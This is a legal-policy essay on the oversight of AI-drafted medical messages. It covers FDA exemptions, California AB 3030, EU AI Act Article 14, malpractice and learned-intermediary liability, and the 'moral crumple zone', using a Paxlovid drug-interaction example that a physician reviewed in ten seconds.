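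Software that gives recommendations to patients can't use this exemption, because the third criterion requires a health professional. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still focuses on tools for professionals. The FDA doesn't examine all patient software, however, because under its existing policies it chooses not to enforce device rules for some software that it considers low-risk. A program is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which gives AI companies a reason to state in their terms that a chatbot isn't for diagnosis or treatment.

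### California's exemption for messages a provider has read

California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. The message must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated it. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed these requirements as existing law.

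Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The law doesn't define those words, set a minimum review time, or require the provider to open the patient's chart. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Under the statute's wording, approving a message without reading it isn't enough, although LexBlog describes the exemption as covering messages a provider has "reviewed and approved".

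Under an earlier version of the bill, even messages reviewed by a provider would have carried the notice, which could have mentioned the review, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version, *AB 3030*. The earlier version also would have protected providers from licence discipline based solely on a failure to comply. Legislators dropped that protection, and the California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) puts violations by physicians under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards.

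If the Paxlovid draft was 90 words long, the physician can't have read it all in ten seconds, so the exemption shouldn't apply and the patient should have received a notice. If it was 35 words, she could have read it all without looking at his question or his medicines, and a medical board or court would have to decide whether that counts as a review. In either case, the patient is unlikely to complain about a missing notice, because without one he doesn't know that AI wrote the message.

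A notice wouldn't have corrected the advice, but it might have prompted him to ask a pharmacist.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Both US rules relax a requirement when a clinician reviews the output. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

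Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, given evidence from other fields that training and instructions don't prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the causes of the bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many drafts each physician has to review.

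When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement. The article doesn't require a second person to confirm a diagnosis or a prescription.

Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the category covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device. It excludes a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. It also excludes a general chatbot if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

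None of these systems has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for emergency triage. The date for medical devices had been 2 August 2027.

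The EU could also narrow the duties before they take effect. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows several of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, to be limited where product law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. The Commission has also proposed revising the device rules so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

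If the Paxlovid draft came from a high-risk device after August 2028, the developer would have to show that it had enabled the physician to recognise and override mistakes. An edit button, a list of known weaknesses and a warning about automation bias might be enough, even if she ignored all three. The ten seconds she had for each message would matter more under Article 26. It requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a physician with so little time arguably lacks support.

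### Malpractice when a physician follows or rejects AI advice

If the man collapsed after taking both drugs, he would probably sue his physician for malpractice. A US court would ask whether a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances would have acted as she did. Etkin and Joralemon think any prescriber would recognise the danger of this combination, so she would have a weak defence. The AI's earlier mistake wouldn't excuse her. If the record system logged how long she had the draft open, he could use her ten-second review as evidence against her, even though no regulator had checked how long she spent.

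The same standard applies when a physician rejects AI advice. Suppose the draft had correctly warned the man about the interaction and the physician had deleted the warning. She would be liable if a prudent physician would have kept it, but not simply because she disagreed with the software. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to document why they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. They also cite legal scholars who expect that, as the tools improve, failing to consult one could become malpractice.

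Jurors may be more lenient towards physicians who agree with an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports a 2021 experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who had received AI advice on treatment. They judged a physician less liable if she provided standard care, and also if she accepted the AI's recommendation, even when it was for nonstandard care. The experiment predates current chatbots and collected individual survey answers rather than jury verdicts. But if real jurors judge the same way, a physician who doubts the AI has a legal incentive to accept its recommendation, which reinforces automation bias.

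### The learned intermediary doctrine

The patient might also want to sue the company that made the AI. In the US, one obstacle could be the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug or device manufacturer has a duty to warn the physician, not the patient. For example, the maker of Paxlovid meets this duty by adequately warning prescribers about drug interactions, and the prescriber must then tell the patient what they need to know.

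Etkin and Joralemon describe the doctrine as a defense against claims that the manufacturer failed to warn. Claims that the company designed the product badly are separate, so *AI in Radiology* is too broad when it describes the doctrine as preventing patients from suing device manufacturers directly.

They distinguish two situations. In the first, a clinician stands between the AI and the patient, as in the Paxlovid example. She is still the intermediary, so the doctrine may protect the AI's developer if the developer adequately warned her about the tool. But some scholars question whether a physician can play this role when she can't see how the system reached its answer.

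*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* makes a similar objection. The doctrine assumes that the physician is well placed to judge a product's risks for her patient, but when an LLM invents convincing evidence, she may be less able than the developer to detect the failure under normal working conditions. This objection is strong for an invented study that takes an hour to trace. It is weak for the Paxlovid draft, because the physician could have looked up the interaction in under a minute.

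In the second situation, the AI advises the patient directly, as it would have if the man had asked ChatGPT instead of his doctor. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the reason for shielding the developer then disappears, because courts have consistently held that a manufacturer must warn the patient when there is no intermediary. They cite *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), in which a baby contracted polio after receiving an oral vaccine at a public clinic where no physician made an individual decision. The court held that the manufacturer should have made sure a warning reached her parents.

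A lawyer might compare the ten-second approval to that clinic and argue that the physician made no individual decision either. If a court agreed, superficial review would protect the developer less. *Beyond Automation* treats the doctrine as a useful analogy outside the US but says it can't simply be transferred there, and notes that European product liability law is changing to cover software.

Even without the shield, a patient would have to show what standard the chatbot should have met. Etkin and Joralemon point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* that malpractice standards don't apply to algorithms and that no court has defined a reasonable AI system. Product liability is one alternative. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product in a design defect claim, despite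 disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case didn't concern medical advice, and it settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so it offers patients limited support.

### Whether physicians must ask about AI advice

Etkin and Joralemon think that as chatbots increasingly advise patients directly, physicians could also acquire a new duty to ask patients about that advice. If courts find it foreseeable that patients will get advice about medicines from chatbots, a physician who never asks about it may fall below the standard of care. This duty would come from ordinary malpractice law, not from the learned intermediary doctrine.

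In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of it.

US accreditation rules already require clinicians to ask about every substance a patient takes, including supplements. That question would reveal a drug the patient had started on a chatbot's advice, but it might not reveal a drug he was thinking of taking, a prescription he had stopped, or a diagnosis the chatbot had suggested. Etkin and Joralemon therefore recommend asking at intake whether the patient has used an AI chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms.

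One objection is that patients have always brought in advice from websites and relatives, and the law hasn't singled those out. Etkin and Joralemon reply that a chatbot's advice appears personal, tends to agree with the user and can be hard to tell from a physician's. They also say patients resist correction of advice they drew out themselves in conversation. These are good reasons for a physician to ask about chatbot use, but they don't establish that the law already requires it. Malpractice depends on what prudent physicians do, and in an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. A court would find it easier to call a failure to ask negligent once professional guidelines recommended the question or most clinics asked it.

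Asking patients whether they have used a chatbot could also increase a physician's liability. Once a patient mentions chatbot advice to stop verapamil, she has to assess that advice and record what she told him. But his answer gives her a chance to prevent harm, and asking takes only a few seconds.

### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

*Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, describes the claim that human oversight creates accountability by making a person responsible, since an AI system can't be held legally liable. This argument for physician review doesn't depend on how many errors the physician catches. The man who got the Paxlovid message knows whom to ask for an explanation. His physician has a licence that a medical board can suspend, and she probably has insurance that can compensate him.

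One objection to holding the reviewing physician liable is that she may take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology.

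*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that the idea that AI systems are only ever advisory is a legal fiction, because clinicians are very unlikely to notice most of a system's errors in daily practice, and even less likely if their employer has told them that the system performs better than they do. The experiment with planted errors supports this concern, because most physicians missed each error.

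The Paxlovid error is a poor example of a crumple zone, because the physician could have caught it by reading the facts on her screen. She deserves some of the blame, but if her clinic sends her 500 messages a week and leaves her ten seconds for each, the clinic made such an error likely and should share responsibility.

Suppose instead that the AI had summarised years of the man's records and left out the verapamil, which appeared only in a scanned letter from a cardiologist. The man didn't mention the drug either. To notice the omission, the physician would have had to read the records herself, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Blaming her for this error would fit Elish's description much better.

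In that case, the patient might receive no compensation. A court could clear the physician because a prudent colleague would also have missed the verapamil, and the developer could still argue that it had to warn only her, not the patient. Her review would then have protected the developer even though it failed to protect the patient. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* similarly warns that patients will find negligence very difficult to prove if even experienced clinicians can't spot an AI's errors.

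Under a no-fault scheme, the patient could receive compensation without proving who was to blame. But the scheme would weaken the incentive to prevent future errors unless it charged developers and clinics more when their tools led to more claims.
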